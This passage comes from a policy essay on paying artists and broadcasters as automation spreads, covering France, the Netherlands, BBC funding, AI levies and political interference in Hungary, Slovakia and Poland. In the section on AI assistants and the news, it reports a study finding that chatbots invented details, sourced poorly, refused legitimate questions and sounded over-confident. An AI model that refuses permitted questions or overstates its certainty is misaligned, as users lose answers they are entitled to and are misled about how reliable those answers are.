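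The French system works well for people who have some paid work but not enough, and badly for people who have none. A dubbing actor whose year falls from 520 hours to 400 because studios use synthetic voices can lose the allowance as well as the wages, although a catch-up rule gives some long-standing claimants a few more months. This weakness became clear during the pandemic, when theatres closed and almost nobody could work the required 507 hours. The government extended existing entitlements until the end of 2021, even for people who had not met the threshold, which in effect turned the insurance into a temporary basic income for those who had previously qualified.

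Live performers would probably keep the French system longest, since audiences want to see a person on stage. Illustrators, translators and novelists face more competition from machines, but the system excludes most of them because they work without an employer.

### The Netherlands: income in return for artworks

Under the guaranteed income scheme for Dutch visual artists mentioned earlier, local authorities paid artists who could not live on their sales. From 1949, they did this in exchange for paintings, prints and sculptures, which became public property. Committees checked that applicants were professional artists and assessed the work they submitted. A few hundred artists took part in the early years and more than three thousand by the early 1980s.

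The authorities had no plan for that much art. Some of it went to offices, schools and hospitals, but the national collection alone had taken in more than 200,000 works by the time the government ended the scheme in 1987, and many of them stayed in storage. The state later offered some works back to the artists and gave others away.

The scheme succeeded in supporting thousands of artists when they could not sell their work. It failed to find an audience for that work, because the authorities accepted pieces to justify the income, whether or not anyone had asked for them. Norway avoids this problem with new novels by sending every copy it buys to a library, where people can borrow it, though libraries can house novels much more easily than large sculptures.

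A scheme that pays artists for their works would be harder to run now, because generated pictures could overwhelm the committees, as machine-written novels could overwhelm Norway's scheme. Paying for works also encourages artists to finish things quickly, whereas the Irish recipients valued the freedom to try things that failed.

Later Dutch schemes no longer required artworks in return. From 1999 until 2012, artists could claim a reduced welfare benefit for up to four years in any ten, and from 2005 they had to earn more each year to keep it. These conditions made sense as long as artists could expect to find enough customers within four years. Ireland's three-year limit depends on a similar expectation, and an artist whose market had disappeared would be no nearer to earning a living when the payments stopped.

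## Public broadcasters as commissioners and distributors

The Dutch authorities filled storerooms with art because they paid for it without planning who would see it. Broadcasters plan for an audience from the start. A BBC commissioning editor with an hour to fill on a Sunday evening, for example, looks for a programme that will suit the people watching. In its annual plan for 2025/26, the BBC reported 21.6 million viewers for the animated film *Wallace & Gromit: Vengeance Most Fowl* and 21 million for the last episode of the sitcom *Gavin & Stacey*, each almost a third of the UK population.

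### From the remit to the screen

The BBC's charter lists its public purposes, and a framework agreement with the government sets out its duties in more detail. Ofcom, the independent media regulator, turns some of these duties into quotas and checks whether the BBC meets them. BBC managers divide the programme budget between genres such as drama, comedy and factual, and the editors in each genre choose among ideas that producers bring them.

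For a drama, the BBC usually pays for a script first and drops many projects at that stage. If it goes ahead, it pays for the right to show the programme, and the producer often finds the rest of the budget from a tax credit and foreign sales. Under terms that British producers won in 2004, an independent company normally keeps the underlying rights, so it can use the income from a hit to develop its next idea. Producers now find it harder to keep their rights, and the profits move overseas, according to the UK government's *Watch this space* (2026), a consultation paper on media policy.

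The BBC spent £1.5 billion on original television in 2025/26 and worked with 310 independent television companies, according to the trade magazine Televisual. It spent another £400 million on original radio, which involved 269 production companies, according to Prolific North's *Scott Mills tops post-Ball and Lineker BBC earnings table*. The two sums together are more than twice the entire income of Arts Council England. In the previous year, the BBC spent £411 million on drama, £251 million on factual programmes, and £224 million on entertainment and comedy, according to its accounts as reported by Broadcast.

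The BBC also employs artists directly, in five orchestras and a professional choir, the BBC Singers. Their members draw salaries and do not have to apply for each project. Tom Kiehl, who heads the trade body UK Music, calls the BBC "the biggest employer and engager of musicians" in the country (Gumble, 2026, *UK Music Chief Urges Government to Safeguard BBC's "Irreplaceable" Role*). UK Music's members benefit from BBC spending, so he is not neutral, but few other British institutions employ several full orchestras. These jobs are not entirely safe. In March 2023 the BBC proposed closing the Singers and cutting a fifth of the salaried posts in its three English orchestras. It kept the choir after musicians and audiences protested.

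### What the quotas count

Quotas stop a broadcaster from filling its schedule with whatever costs least. The licence Ofcom issued in 2017 required at least three-quarters of the hours on BBC One to be original productions, meaning programmes commissioned for British viewers rather than bought in. A quarter of eligible television hours must come from independent producers, and half of network hours must be made outside London. In 2025/26, according to Televisual, almost 70% of hours were made outside London, but only 59% of commissioning money was spent there. If the two figures cover the same programmes, an hour made outside London cost roughly 40% less than one made in London. A broadcaster could meet a quota set in hours with cheap daytime shows, so the BBC also sets itself a spending target.

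Commercial channels such as ITV and Channel 5 also accept quotas in return for benefits, most importantly one of the first five positions on the television's channel list. The government admits that these benefits are losing value as viewers move online. If their value falls far enough, a commercial broadcaster could decide that the quotas cost more than the benefits are worth and give up its public service status. The BBC does not have this choice because its obligations come from its charter.

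None of these quotas counts human work as such. To qualify as regional, a programme must pass two of three tests: where the producer is based, where the company spends the budget and where the off-screen staff work. A company in Cardiff could pass with a local office and a single local producer, even if it spent most of its budget on AI software from California. The tests spread jobs around the country reasonably well only because making television has always required many people.

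### The effect on private companies

Private media companies have complained about the BBC for decades. If it offers something free, fewer people will watch or pay for a commercial version, and some private services may never start. In 2007 the BBC's governing body suspended BBC Jam, a free online learning service with a £150 million budget, after educational publishers complained to the European Commission.

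Public broadcasting can displace commercial services, an effect economists call crowding out. Berry and Waldfogel's *Public Radio in the United States* (1999) compared American cities and found that in large markets public stations displaced commercial classical stations and, to a lesser extent, jazz stations. Small markets could rarely support a commercial classical station anyway, so a public one added something new. Sehl, Fletcher and Picard's *Crowding Out* (2020) compared European Union countries and found little evidence that those with strong public broadcasters had weaker commercial television or people less willing to pay for online news. Such comparisons can't easily isolate the effect of public broadcasting, because a rich country can afford both a generous public broadcaster and healthy private ones.

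In *What If There Were No BBC Television?* (2014), Barwise and Picard estimated that investment in new British programmes would fall by between a quarter and a half if the BBC's channels disappeared. Commercial rivals would earn more from advertising and subscriptions, but they would spend only part of the gain on such programmes. The size of the fall comes from a model that depends on guesses about how much more households would pay for subscriptions, but a fall is plausible because the BBC spends an unusually large share of its income on British work.

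Private broadcasters and private producers have different interests in public broadcasting. The BBC competes with ITV for viewers, but it commissions programmes from 310 independent companies. Supporters of the BBC also argue that competition from a channel without advertisements forces commercial channels to make better programmes. That is harder to test, because no one can observe British television without the BBC.

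The *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026), by the cross-party Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee of MPs, identifies a clearer case of waste, in which the BBC has outbid commercial channels for foreign series such as *Suits* and *Schitt's Creek*. British viewers would probably have seen these shows anyway, and the extra money goes to the shows' foreign owners.

After automation, crowding out would do less harm in some cases and more in others. If a BBC comedy takes viewers from a channel of machine-made sketches, no comedian loses a job. But if only a few private companies still hire writers and actors, a publicly funded rival that takes their viewers could put those companies out of business.

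### Where viewers now look

The BBC can support culture in this way only while people watch it. Broadcast television reached 92% of people in the UK in an average week in 2015 and 54% in 2025, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (2026). Deegan's *Public Media 2028* quotes an Ofcom figure of 70% for 2025, which covers only adults and counts broadcasters' content more widely. Live and recorded viewing of scheduled television fell from 125 minutes a day in 2024 to 111 in 2025.

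Much of this viewing has moved to the broadcasters' own apps. People watched about 4.5 billion hours on iPlayer in 2024/25, or about eleven minutes a day per person in the country. When Ofcom asked viewers which service they turn to first, 26% named Netflix and 25% the BBC. Younger people have moved further from the broadcasters. People aged 16 to 24 spend 74% of their video viewing time on video-sharing and streaming services, according to the government's consultation paper, and YouTube is the most-watched service among children aged 4 to 15.

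A mass audience also spreads the cost of a programme. An hour of drama that costs £2 million works out at 25p a viewer if eight million people watch, and £1 if two million do. A smaller audience makes the programme harder to defend to the people who paid for it.

### AI assistants and the news

Some people now get their news from chatbots that summarize broadcasters' reports. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested four such chatbots in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about current affairs in 14 languages. They judged more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the assistant separated opinion from fact.

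The EBU reported that 45% of the assistants' answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers, and 20% contained major factual errors, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The companion guide by the BBC and EBU also lists refusals to answer legitimate questions and an over-confident tone as problems.

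Assistants were already improving when the journalists judged their answers in June and July 2025. The BBC and EBU found that 37% of answers to the BBC's questions had significant problems, down from 51% in an earlier BBC test. The journalists worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for attention, and they did not judge human-written summaries by the same standard. The EBU was still quoting the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), although developers had replaced the models several times by then.

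More recent tests by others had mixed results. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard in which chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) found that chatbots in three other tests got facts right but misjudged context, and so could make conspiracy theories look respectable.

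Losing contact with audiences may be a bigger problem for broadcasters than inaccurate AI answers. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that the share of people who use chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, and that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. Even if an assistant were perfectly accurate, the BBC could still pay for the reporting and lose contact with its audience. Drama is safer, because a summary of *Line of Duty* does not replace watching it. But an assistant could leave the series out when people ask what to watch, and the EBU study did not test recommendations.

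### Prominence rules

Prominence rules require devices and services to make public service programmes easy to find. On traditional television, the law gives public service broadcasters the first five places on the channel list. The Media Act 2024 extends the idea to apps. According to Parallel Parliament's *Broadcasting* (2026), a minister explained in January 2026 that certain television platforms will have to carry iPlayer, ITVX and similar apps and give them "appropriate prominence". The app rules were still not fully in force in mid-2026, and CMS's *Government consultation on a new direction for UK media* expected full implementation to take some time.

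These rules get the iPlayer app onto the first screen of a smart television, but they don't affect what viewers see on YouTube, where software chooses most of what appears. Ofcom therefore recommended that such platforms give public service content prominence and fair commercial terms, with legislation as a possible backstop. The government prefers voluntary deals, such as the January 2026 deal for the BBC to make programmes specifically for YouTube. But it is considering a law requiring social media companies to display public service journalism prominently.

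According to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises hearings, YouTube's representatives argued against compulsory prominence at a hearing with MPs in March 2026. They said that YouTube's recommendations already favour good material and that the BBC had put too little on YouTube. The criticism of the BBC was fair before the January deal took effect, but more uploads won't help much if YouTube rarely recommends them.

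This kind of rule is harder to apply to chatbots, which may give a single answer instead of a channel list with a first place or a screen with a top row. A regulator could require chatbots to name and link to their sources, though most users would apparently not follow the links.

### What the two committees proposed

The Lords committee accepts that the BBC needs to be on YouTube and similar services, but acknowledges that the BBC loses control over presentation there, along with audience data and a direct relationship with viewers. It wants the next charter to support both the BBC's own apps and outside distribution. It also asks ministers to set minimum terms for deals between public broadcasters and video platforms, covering prominence, access to data and fair value, and to legislate if voluntary agreements fail.

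MPs on the Commons committee want the BBC to open its buildings to independent online creators. This would cost much less than commissioning work from them. It would also tend to help human makers without anyone having to check how they work, because a studio is most useful to people who perform, film or record. But it would not pay them, and a building in Salford is little help to a video maker in Cornwall. The MPs also back making original BBC programmes for YouTube and putting shows from other public broadcasters, such as Channel 4, on iPlayer, according to Moss (2026), in *BBC licence fee costs should reduce and cover more than TV*.

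The Lords committee also welcomes talks about sharing iPlayer, as long as the partners keep their own brands. Viewers would be more likely to look first on a bigger joint service, but more of British television would then depend on one organisation's recommendation software.

The committees seem to agree less on how far the BBC should pursue income. The MPs want more commercial revenue. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee, warned that a formal duty to promote economic growth could push the BBC towards "more generic, more exportable content". The broadcasting union Bectu makes a similar complaint about "Netflixisation" in its *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026) submission. But selling abroad doesn't always make programmes bland. *Death Valley*, a detective comedy set in Wales, sold to more than 100 markets, according to S&P Global (2026).

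### Broadcasters' own use of AI

Public broadcasters also use the technology that threatens their suppliers. In June 2025 the BBC announced two newsroom trials. In one, journalists used an approved prompt to produce bullet-point summaries of long articles, then checked and edited them. In the other, a model trained by the BBC rewrote local reporters' stories in the BBC's house style, and a senior journalist reviewed each one. In both trials, AI did routine writing that junior staff might otherwise have learned from.

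In its principles for generative AI, the BBC promises to put talent and creativity first. Its marketing staff still used AI in 2024 to help write promotional messages for *Doctor Who*. After viewers complained, the BBC said it had no plans to do so again. Channel 4, which is publicly owned but funded by advertising, broadcast a documentary in October 2025 with an AI-generated presenter and told viewers only at the end. The channel described the broadcast as a stunt to show how convincing the technology had become.

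In October 2024 the Polish public radio station OFF Radio Kraków relaunched with three AI presenters, weeks after letting go of about a dozen human contributors. One presenter "interviewed" the poet Wisława Szymborska, who died in 2012. The station's head said he had let the contributors go because almost nobody was listening, not because of AI. More than 20,000 people signed a petition against the experiment, and he ended it after about a week instead of the planned three months.

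The protesters in Kraków noticed the change because an AI voice had replaced a presenter they knew. They would have been less likely to notice if the station had quietly used AI to write its scripts. Savings of that kind will tempt the BBC, whose public income has fallen by 40% in real terms over 16 years, according to *MPs’ proposals fail to match the scale of crises facing the BBC*, by the campaign group the Media Reform Coalition. A 10% saving on original television would be worth £150 million, but the BBC expected its total spending on content to fall by about that much in 2025/26. The savings might therefore only offset cuts and not pay for any additional writers or actors.

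Regulators could check how much human labour goes into a broadcaster's programmes more easily than an arts council can check how much goes into a novel. The BBC and its producers have payrolls, contracts and credits, so Ofcom could ask what share of each programme's budget went to writers, performers and crew, and set a minimum as it does for regional production. A minimum would protect paid work without banning AI effects or subtitles. It would also make programmes more expensive than those of commercial rivals without one, and the BBC would need public money to cover the difference.

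## How the money is raised and how many artists it could support

Requiring a minimum share of human labour in BBC programmes would cost money, and so would paying a lasting income to artists who lose their clients to machines. Governments can raise this money through general taxation, a household fee, a lottery, a levy on the culture industry or the returns on an endowment. These sources raise very different sums, and automation would shrink some of them but not others.

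### Five sources of money

| Source | Example and yearly size | What makes it unsteady | Likely effect of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Arts Council England's government grant, £578 million | Ministers can change it at each budget | Falls with wages unless governments tax something else |
| Household fee | BBC television licence, £3,879 million | People who stop watching live television can stop paying | Small, though poorer households find it harder to pay |
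| Lottery | Arts Council England's lottery income, £250 million | Nobody has to buy a ticket | Falls if players have less to spend |
| Industry levy | French levies for film and television, roughly €750 million | It follows sales, which can collapse | Survives as long as people pay for films, whoever makes them |
| Endowment | Canada Council's original fund, C$50 million in all | Inflation and bad markets erode it | Could grow if company profits grow |

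General taxation depends heavily on wages. Income tax and national insurance bring in more than half of what the UK tax authority collects, and most of that comes from earnings. When a publisher spends £100 on a staff illustrator whose earnings are already above the tax thresholds, about £87 is pay and £13 is the employer's national insurance, at 2026 rates. The illustrator pays 28% of that £87 in income tax and national insurance, so the state collects about £37 in total. If software does the job for almost nothing and the publisher keeps the £100 as profit, corporation tax brings in £25, a third less. If the publisher pays the £100 to an AI company that books its profits abroad, the state may collect almost nothing.

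A government could make up the lost revenue by taxing profits or spending more heavily, and it would have strong reasons to, because the same revenue funds hospitals and pensions. But arts grants would then compete with a growing bill for unemployment benefits.

The arts receive a fixed fifth of the money that the UK's National Lottery raises for good causes, so ministers do not bargain over the amount each year. But poorer households spend a larger share of their income on lottery tickets, and are less likely to go to the theatre or opera that those tickets help to fund.

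France's national film centre, the CNC, takes 10.72% of the price of every cinema ticket. It also collects a tax on television companies and 5.15% of what streaming and video services earn from French customers. Tickets for American films are taxed too, but only French and other qualifying productions can receive money from the fund. Part of the money goes automatically to producers in proportion to their past sales, on condition that they invest it in new work. Committees award the rest.

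Because the levy falls on sales, a film made entirely by machines would be taxed as much as one with a crew of two hundred if both sold equally well. But revenue from the ticket tax collapsed when cinemas closed in 2020, and finance ministers are tempted to draw on a large fund. The French state took several hundred million euros from the CNC's reserves in 2025.

An endowment frees a funder from annual budgets, but somebody has to provide the capital first. A fund that pays out 4% a year needs capital of 25 times its annual spending. At that rate, the £10 million that Wigmore Hall raised would pay out about £400,000 a year, slightly more than the public grant the hall gave up. The £20 billion endowment that Deegan proposes for public service news would pay out £800 million a year.

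The Canada Council opened in 1957 with a C$50 million endowment from inheritance taxes on the estates of two industrialists. By the mid-1960s its plans had outgrown its investment income, and it turned to Parliament for annual grants. A larger fund might do well under automation if it held shares in the companies that replaced workers, since its income would rise as wages fell.

### The BBC's shrinking base

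Nobody needs a television licence to listen to BBC radio or read the BBC's news website. In 2025/26, 94% of adults used the BBC in an average month, but fewer than 80% of households paid for it, according to the BBC's licence fee accounts.

The auditor's report in those accounts shows that paid licences fell by 587,000, or 2.6%, to 22.0 million. The price rose by 2.9%, so revenue grew by 0.9%, less than inflation. If the number of payers fell by 2.6% a year for ten years, it would be 23% lower, and the price of a £180 licence would have to rise by about 30%, to about £234 in today's money, to keep the BBC's income level in real terms. Higher prices would probably lead still more people to give up their licences. The BBC group already ran a deficit of £121 million in 2025/26 (S&P Global).

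The BBC estimates that evasion accounts for around £525 million of the loss each year, nearly as much as the government gives Arts Council England. About 3.7 million addresses have declared that they need no licence, and BBC research suggests that roughly half of them still watch programmes that require one. Collecting the licence fee cost £190.5 million in 2025/26, up 15% in a year, partly because the BBC can reach a growing number of unlicensed households only by post.

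### The options before the charter ends

The UK government has to decide how to fund the BBC before the current charter runs out at the end of 2027. It opened the debate in December 2025 with a consultation paper, *Britain’s Story*. The options it considered were changes to the licence fee, more income from programme sales, advertising on some or all BBC services, and subscriptions for older programmes or for entertainment. The government ruled out "a new tax on households", general taxation and a levy on the revenues of streaming services, according to Cord Busters, a British site about television.

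On 8 December 2026 the culture secretary said ministers were considering a flat household levy, an idea she had rejected in July, and had ruled out only general taxation and full commercialisation. The government had not yet published the white paper that will set out its preferred model, though she had promised to publish it before Christmas (Inquisitr's *Lisa Nandy says UK considering household levy* (2026)).

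Another option is to require people who watch only services such as Netflix or Disney+ to buy a licence. In *Adding streaming to the licence fee could give BBC additional £1.6 billion* (Priestley, 2026), the consultancy Ampere Analysis estimates that this would raise an extra £1.6 billion a year at current prices. Raising that much would take almost nine million fees of £180, but only five or six million UK households have no licence today. The estimate therefore looks too high as a gain on current income, though it might be right when compared with a future in which many more households had given up their licences.

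The streaming proposal has proved unpopular. More than 600,000 people had signed a petition against it by the start of December (Hibbs, 2026, *PM says TV licence fee must be "fair to everyone"*). It also divided the cabinet, and the Trump administration objected that it would harm American companies, according to Timson (2026), in *Can Andy Burnham solve the BBC’s funding fix?*

A household levy would spread the cost more widely. The UK has about 28.6 million households, so a charge of £136 each would match the licence revenue of 2025/26. Exemptions would quickly cancel that advantage, because if a fifth of households paid nothing, the rest would each owe about £170. Germany has charged every household since 2013, whether or not it owns a television. The rate is €18.36 a month, or about €220 a year.

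The British Academy (2026), the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, told MPs that most other countries have replaced their licence fees with general taxation or a household levy. It considers a flat levy with discounts the closest substitute for the licence fee. The Media Reform Coalition (2026) wants to collect a levy through council tax, the local property tax, with an independent body setting the rate. The producers' association Pact told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee that it also backs a levy, though its members earn much of their income from BBC commissions.

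Voters are much less keen on a household levy. In a YouGov poll of 4,766 adults on 4 December, 7% chose a levy, 28% preferred a licence fee and 37% wanted no public funding for the BBC. Another survey, for the coalition Broadcast 2040+, found 21% in favour of a levy. The main objection is that it would be unfair to make people who never use the BBC pay, with no way to opt out. Opting out of the licence fee is also one of the few ways audiences can show the BBC that they are unhappy.

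Nandy rejects general taxation because a government could threaten the BBC's grant whenever it disliked a programme. Her argument is good, but it also applies partly to the licence fee, because ministers set the price. Chivers (2026), in *A blueprint for permanent decline*, quotes the former chancellor George Osborne saying this lets a chancellor "basically boss the BBC around on its finances". Advertising would reduce that power but take money from ITV and newspapers, which sell to the same advertisers.

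If the aim is to keep paying writers and actors after automation, a household levy has a clear advantage over the TV licence. It would raise the same sum whether people watched BBC One, YouTube or programmes that an AI system made for them on demand. Its yield would not fall automatically with wages, though a flat charge takes the same amount from a barrister and a cleaner. Already, 53% of households on the licence's easiest payment plan fall behind on their instalments.

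### Levies on AI companies

Several governments and campaign groups want AI companies to pay for culture directly. No national levy of this kind was in force in early December 2026, and the proposals differ in what they would charge for and who would get the money.

| Proposal | What it would charge for | Who would receive the money |
|---|---|---|
| German government, November 2026 | AI output that competes directly with human work | Rights holders, through collecting societies or their own licences |
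| Open Future, November 2026 | Training AI models | Creators and rights holders collectively |
| Australian options, autumn 2026 | Use of copyright works, under a compulsory or collective licence | Rights holders |
| US bill, September 2026 | Tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process | Housing, infrastructure, and care for children and older people |

The German plan went to the European Commission on 27 November. Rights holders who let AI companies train freely on their work would share in royalties that collecting societies gather, while those who refused could negotiate their own licences. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* that Germany has not yet settled how to calculate the fee or what counts as direct competition. Direct competition is hard to define. An AI-written romance on Amazon plainly competes with romances written by people, but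 a chatbot's advice on a failing marriage might also replace a book.

*Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), by the European think tank Open Future, proposes charging for training instead, which avoids having to judge each output. It argues that individual licences can never cover most of the material models learn from, because the largest developers make deals with the largest rights holders and leave everyone else out. The French AI company Mistral called for a European content levy earlier that year. A company in its position might well prefer a predictable charge to years of lawsuits.

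All the European plans work through copyright rather than tax. One likely reason is that EU tax laws need the agreement of all 27 member states, while copyright laws can pass by a qualified majority. Copyright pays people for works they have already made, so a 22-year-old writing her first novel would receive nothing.

Even writers and musicians whose work is licensed may not receive the money, because publishers and record labels often own the rights (Rijo, 2026, *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*). A law could reserve a share of the fees for new work. France charges a levy on phones and storage devices to compensate for private copying, and collecting societies must spend a quarter of it on new creation, live performance and training. A similar rule for AI would direct part of the copyright payments to the arts.

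Not all creators want a levy. Australia's government ruled out a copyright exception for AI training in 2025, but by autumn 2026 it was considering compulsory licences that would let developers use works without permission. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), whose members range from individual artists to large media businesses, told the prime minister that such licences would pay creators a tiny fraction of what their work is worth, breach copyright treaties and end the market for voluntary deals. AI companies had earlier offered to finance a fund for Australian creatives, which also met resistance (So, 2026). If the companies controlled such a fund, they could close it.

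A plain tax on AI avoids the question of who owns what. *The idiot's case for taxing AI to subsidize human journalists and scientists* (Pearce, 2026) argues for one because it is simple. But once the money reaches the treasury, culture has to compete with other public spending, and the proposed American token tax would spend nothing on the arts (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). A European tax on AI would also fall mostly on American companies, so the US government would probably object, as it did to the streaming proposal. Any tax on sales would also miss some AI use, because people can download free models and run them on their own computers.

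An AI levy is attractive because it would raise more money as machines did more of the work. The rate need not be very high: at 5.15%, the French rate for streaming services, €33 billion of taxable sales would yield €1.7 billion a year.

### Federal Project Number One

The United States tried to employ artists on a large scale during the Great Depression. In 1935 the Works Progress Administration, the federal agency that created jobs for the unemployed, set up Federal Project Number One with an initial $27 million, just over half a percent of that year's $4.88 billion relief programme. The project had branches for art, music, theatre and writing, as well as a survey of historical records, and employed about 40,000 people at its peak in 1936.

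The music branch took on around 16,000 people, about one for every ten musicians and music teachers in the 1930 census, and they played in free concerts and taught classes. Many had lost their jobs to machines, as cinemas had employed thousands of players to accompany silent films and dismissed them when sound arrived in the late 1920s.

Most recruits had to prove they were poor enough for public relief, and in New York they earned about $24 a week. Officials could also hire a limited number of people who did not qualify for relief, such as experienced directors. The art branch employed Jackson Pollock and Mark Rothko before either was famous, and the writers' branch employed Ralph Ellison and Zora Neale Hurston. Hiring by need produced some good work and a great deal that is now forgotten.

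The programme's artists made more than 100,000 paintings and about 2,500 murals. Its writers produced a guidebook to every state and recorded the memories of more than 2,000 people born into slavery, and historians still use these records. The theatre branch reached around 30 million people in four years, many of whom had never seen a play. Its productions included Orson Welles's *Macbeth*, staged in Harlem with an all-Black cast.

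Congress shut the theatre branch in June 1939, after hearings in which its opponents accused it of spreading communism. The states took over the other branches, and local sponsors had to pay a quarter of the cost. The war then created jobs, and the last branches closed in 1943. Officials sold some of the unwanted canvases as scrap by the pound.

Federal Project Number One was a remedy for unemployment, so it lost its purpose when unemployment ended. A government that employed artists because of automation could not expect the need to end within eight years, as it did then. Even at its peak, the federal project supported about one American in 3,200. Ireland's basic income for artists, with 2,000 places in a country of 5.4 million people, supports about one person in 2,700.

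### How many artists a budget could support

An Irish-style income costs €16,900 a year per artist, so supporting 2,000 artists costs €33.8 million a year and supporting 100,000 would cost €1.69 billion. At the July 2026 exchange rate, that is about £14,400 per artist and £1.44 billion for 100,000.

The number of artists depends on who is counted. More than 10,000 people applied to the Irish scheme in 2026, about one resident in 540. At the same rate, the United Kingdom would have roughly 128,000 artists, though some Irish artists surely did not apply. The wider creative industries, which include advertising, software and fashion, provide about 2.4 million British jobs. Their output was worth £124 billion in 2023, according to the UK government.

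The next table shows how many people each source could support if it paid for nothing else.

| Source of money | Yearly sum | Irish-style incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Arts Council England's whole income | £843 million | 58,000 |
| A £20 billion endowment, paying out 4% | £800 million | 55,000 |
| Ampere's estimate for a licence fee on streaming | £1.6 billion | 111,000 |
| The BBC's whole licence revenue | £3,879 million | 269,000 |

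None of these sums is really available for this purpose. If Arts Council England spent its whole budget on incomes, it could support just under half of the estimated 128,000 artists, and hundreds of the theatres, orchestras and galleries that employ them would close. The £1.6 billion would belong to the BBC. New money would be needed. In Ireland, paying all 10,000 applicants would cost €169 million a year, more than the Irish arts council's entire 2025 budget of about €140 million.

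The same sum is small beside a national budget. Incomes for 100,000 British artists would cost around 0.05% of the country's yearly output, so a government that wanted to pay them could. The state would also recover some of the cost, as it did with about 37% in the Irish trial. If automation left artists with no other work, they would pay less tax, but the income would partly replace benefits they would otherwise claim. An Irish jobseeker can get about €254 a week, so raising that to €325 for an unemployed painter would cost the state about €71 a week more, or about €3,700 a year.

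The gap between the cost of supporting artists and the money available is wider in the United States. The National Endowment for the Arts counted about 2.4 million working artists in the late 2010s, nearly half of them designers and architects. Paying each of them $1,000 a month, the amount the New York scheme paid, would cost about $29 billion a year. The Endowment's 2025 budget of $207 million would support about 17,000 of them, or 0.7%.

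Public money could therefore support most of the poets, painters, composers and playwrights in a rich country on a modest income, but it could not replace the market for commercial culture. Giving the same payment to everyone in Britain's creative industries would cost £35 billion a year, nine times the BBC's licence revenue. Paying 100,000 people would cover only about 4% of those workers.

Costs also vary between art forms. A poet needs little beyond time, whereas the £2 million spent on one hour of an expensive television drama would support 139 poets for a year. The BBC's drama budget of £411 million would support 28,000. A funder with a fixed sum could support many writers, painters and composers but only a few films, operas and television series, most of which would still need paying audiences.

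## Political control and the withdrawal of funding

A government that pays for culture can also stop paying, or pay only for work it likes. The arm's length principle keeps ministers from picking individual works, so political control is usually less direct. A government can appoint loyal people to run an institution, cut its budget, attach conditions to its grants or cancel awards already made. It may not need to do this often, because artists who fear losing funding will avoid risky subjects without being told to.

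### Appointments in Hungary, Slovakia and Poland

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010 and rewrote the media law. Parliament appointed Fidesz's candidates to all five seats on a new Media Council for nine-year terms. The council's chair appoints the head of MTVA, which employs the staff of public television and radio. In a 2019 recording that Radio Free Europe later published, an editor told staff that the institution did not support the opposition in the coming European election, and that anyone who disagreed could resign. Before the 2022 general election, public television gave the opposition's prime ministerial candidate five minutes of airtime.

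The Hungarian Academy of Arts began in 1992 as a private society of mostly conservative artists. Hungary's 2011 constitution made it a public body, and the government gave it a budget, a say in who awards National Cultural Fund grants, and control of the Műcsarnok, a leading exhibition hall in Budapest. Its members draw a monthly allowance for life. György Fekete, its president at the time, expected members to show commitment to the nation as well as talent. Artists outside the academy could still work and exhibit, but people chosen partly for their outlook now influenced who received grants.

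Slovakia's government moved faster after Robert Fico returned as prime minister in October 2023. In mid-2024 parliament abolished the public broadcaster, RTVS, and replaced it with STVR. This ended the term of RTVS's director-general about three years early, although he had broken no rule. In August 2024 the culture minister, Martina Šimkovičová, dismissed the heads of the Slovak National Theatre and the Slovak National Gallery within two days. Thousands of people protested, but neither got the job back. A change in the law also gave the minister more influence over the board of the Slovak Arts Council, and the board can now overrule the council's expert committees.

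In Poland, the Law and Justice party came to power in 2015 and within weeks passed a law that removed the managers of public television and radio. Jacek Kurski, a former politician from the party, became head of the television company, TVP. More than 200 journalists resigned or lost their jobs. International observers of the 2020 presidential election concluded that TVP had campaigned for the sitting president.

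Donald Tusk's coalition won the 2023 election, but it could not change the media law because the president, an ally of Law and Justice, could veto its bills. The culture minister instead used the state's powers as TVP's owner to dismiss its board in December 2023, and TVP's news channel went off the air the next day. When the president vetoed the broadcaster's funding, the minister put the company into liquidation and appointed a liquidator to run it. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, which had criticised TVP's bias for years, doubted that this was legal. Viewers got less one-sided news, but TVP's independence still depended on the minister choosing not to interfere.

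### Conditions on American arts grants

In 1990, after a controversy over two projects, Congress told the National Endowment for the Arts to consider "general standards of decency and respect" for Americans' beliefs when judging artistic merit. The Supreme Court upheld this wording in *NEA v. Finley* (1998) because it was only advisory and singled out no viewpoint, but warned that a penalty on disfavoured viewpoints would be "a different case".

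In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies not to fund the promotion of "gender ideology", his order's term for the idea that gender identity can replace biological sex. On 6 February the National Endowment for the Arts began requiring applicants to promise to comply. Four arts organisations sued a month later, and the Endowment suspended the requirement within days. On 30 April it announced that its chair would instead review whether each recommended project promoted gender ideology. The organisations' lawyers, Cole, Labinger and colleagues (2026), point out in *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* that the government admitted during the case that this review could only count against a project.

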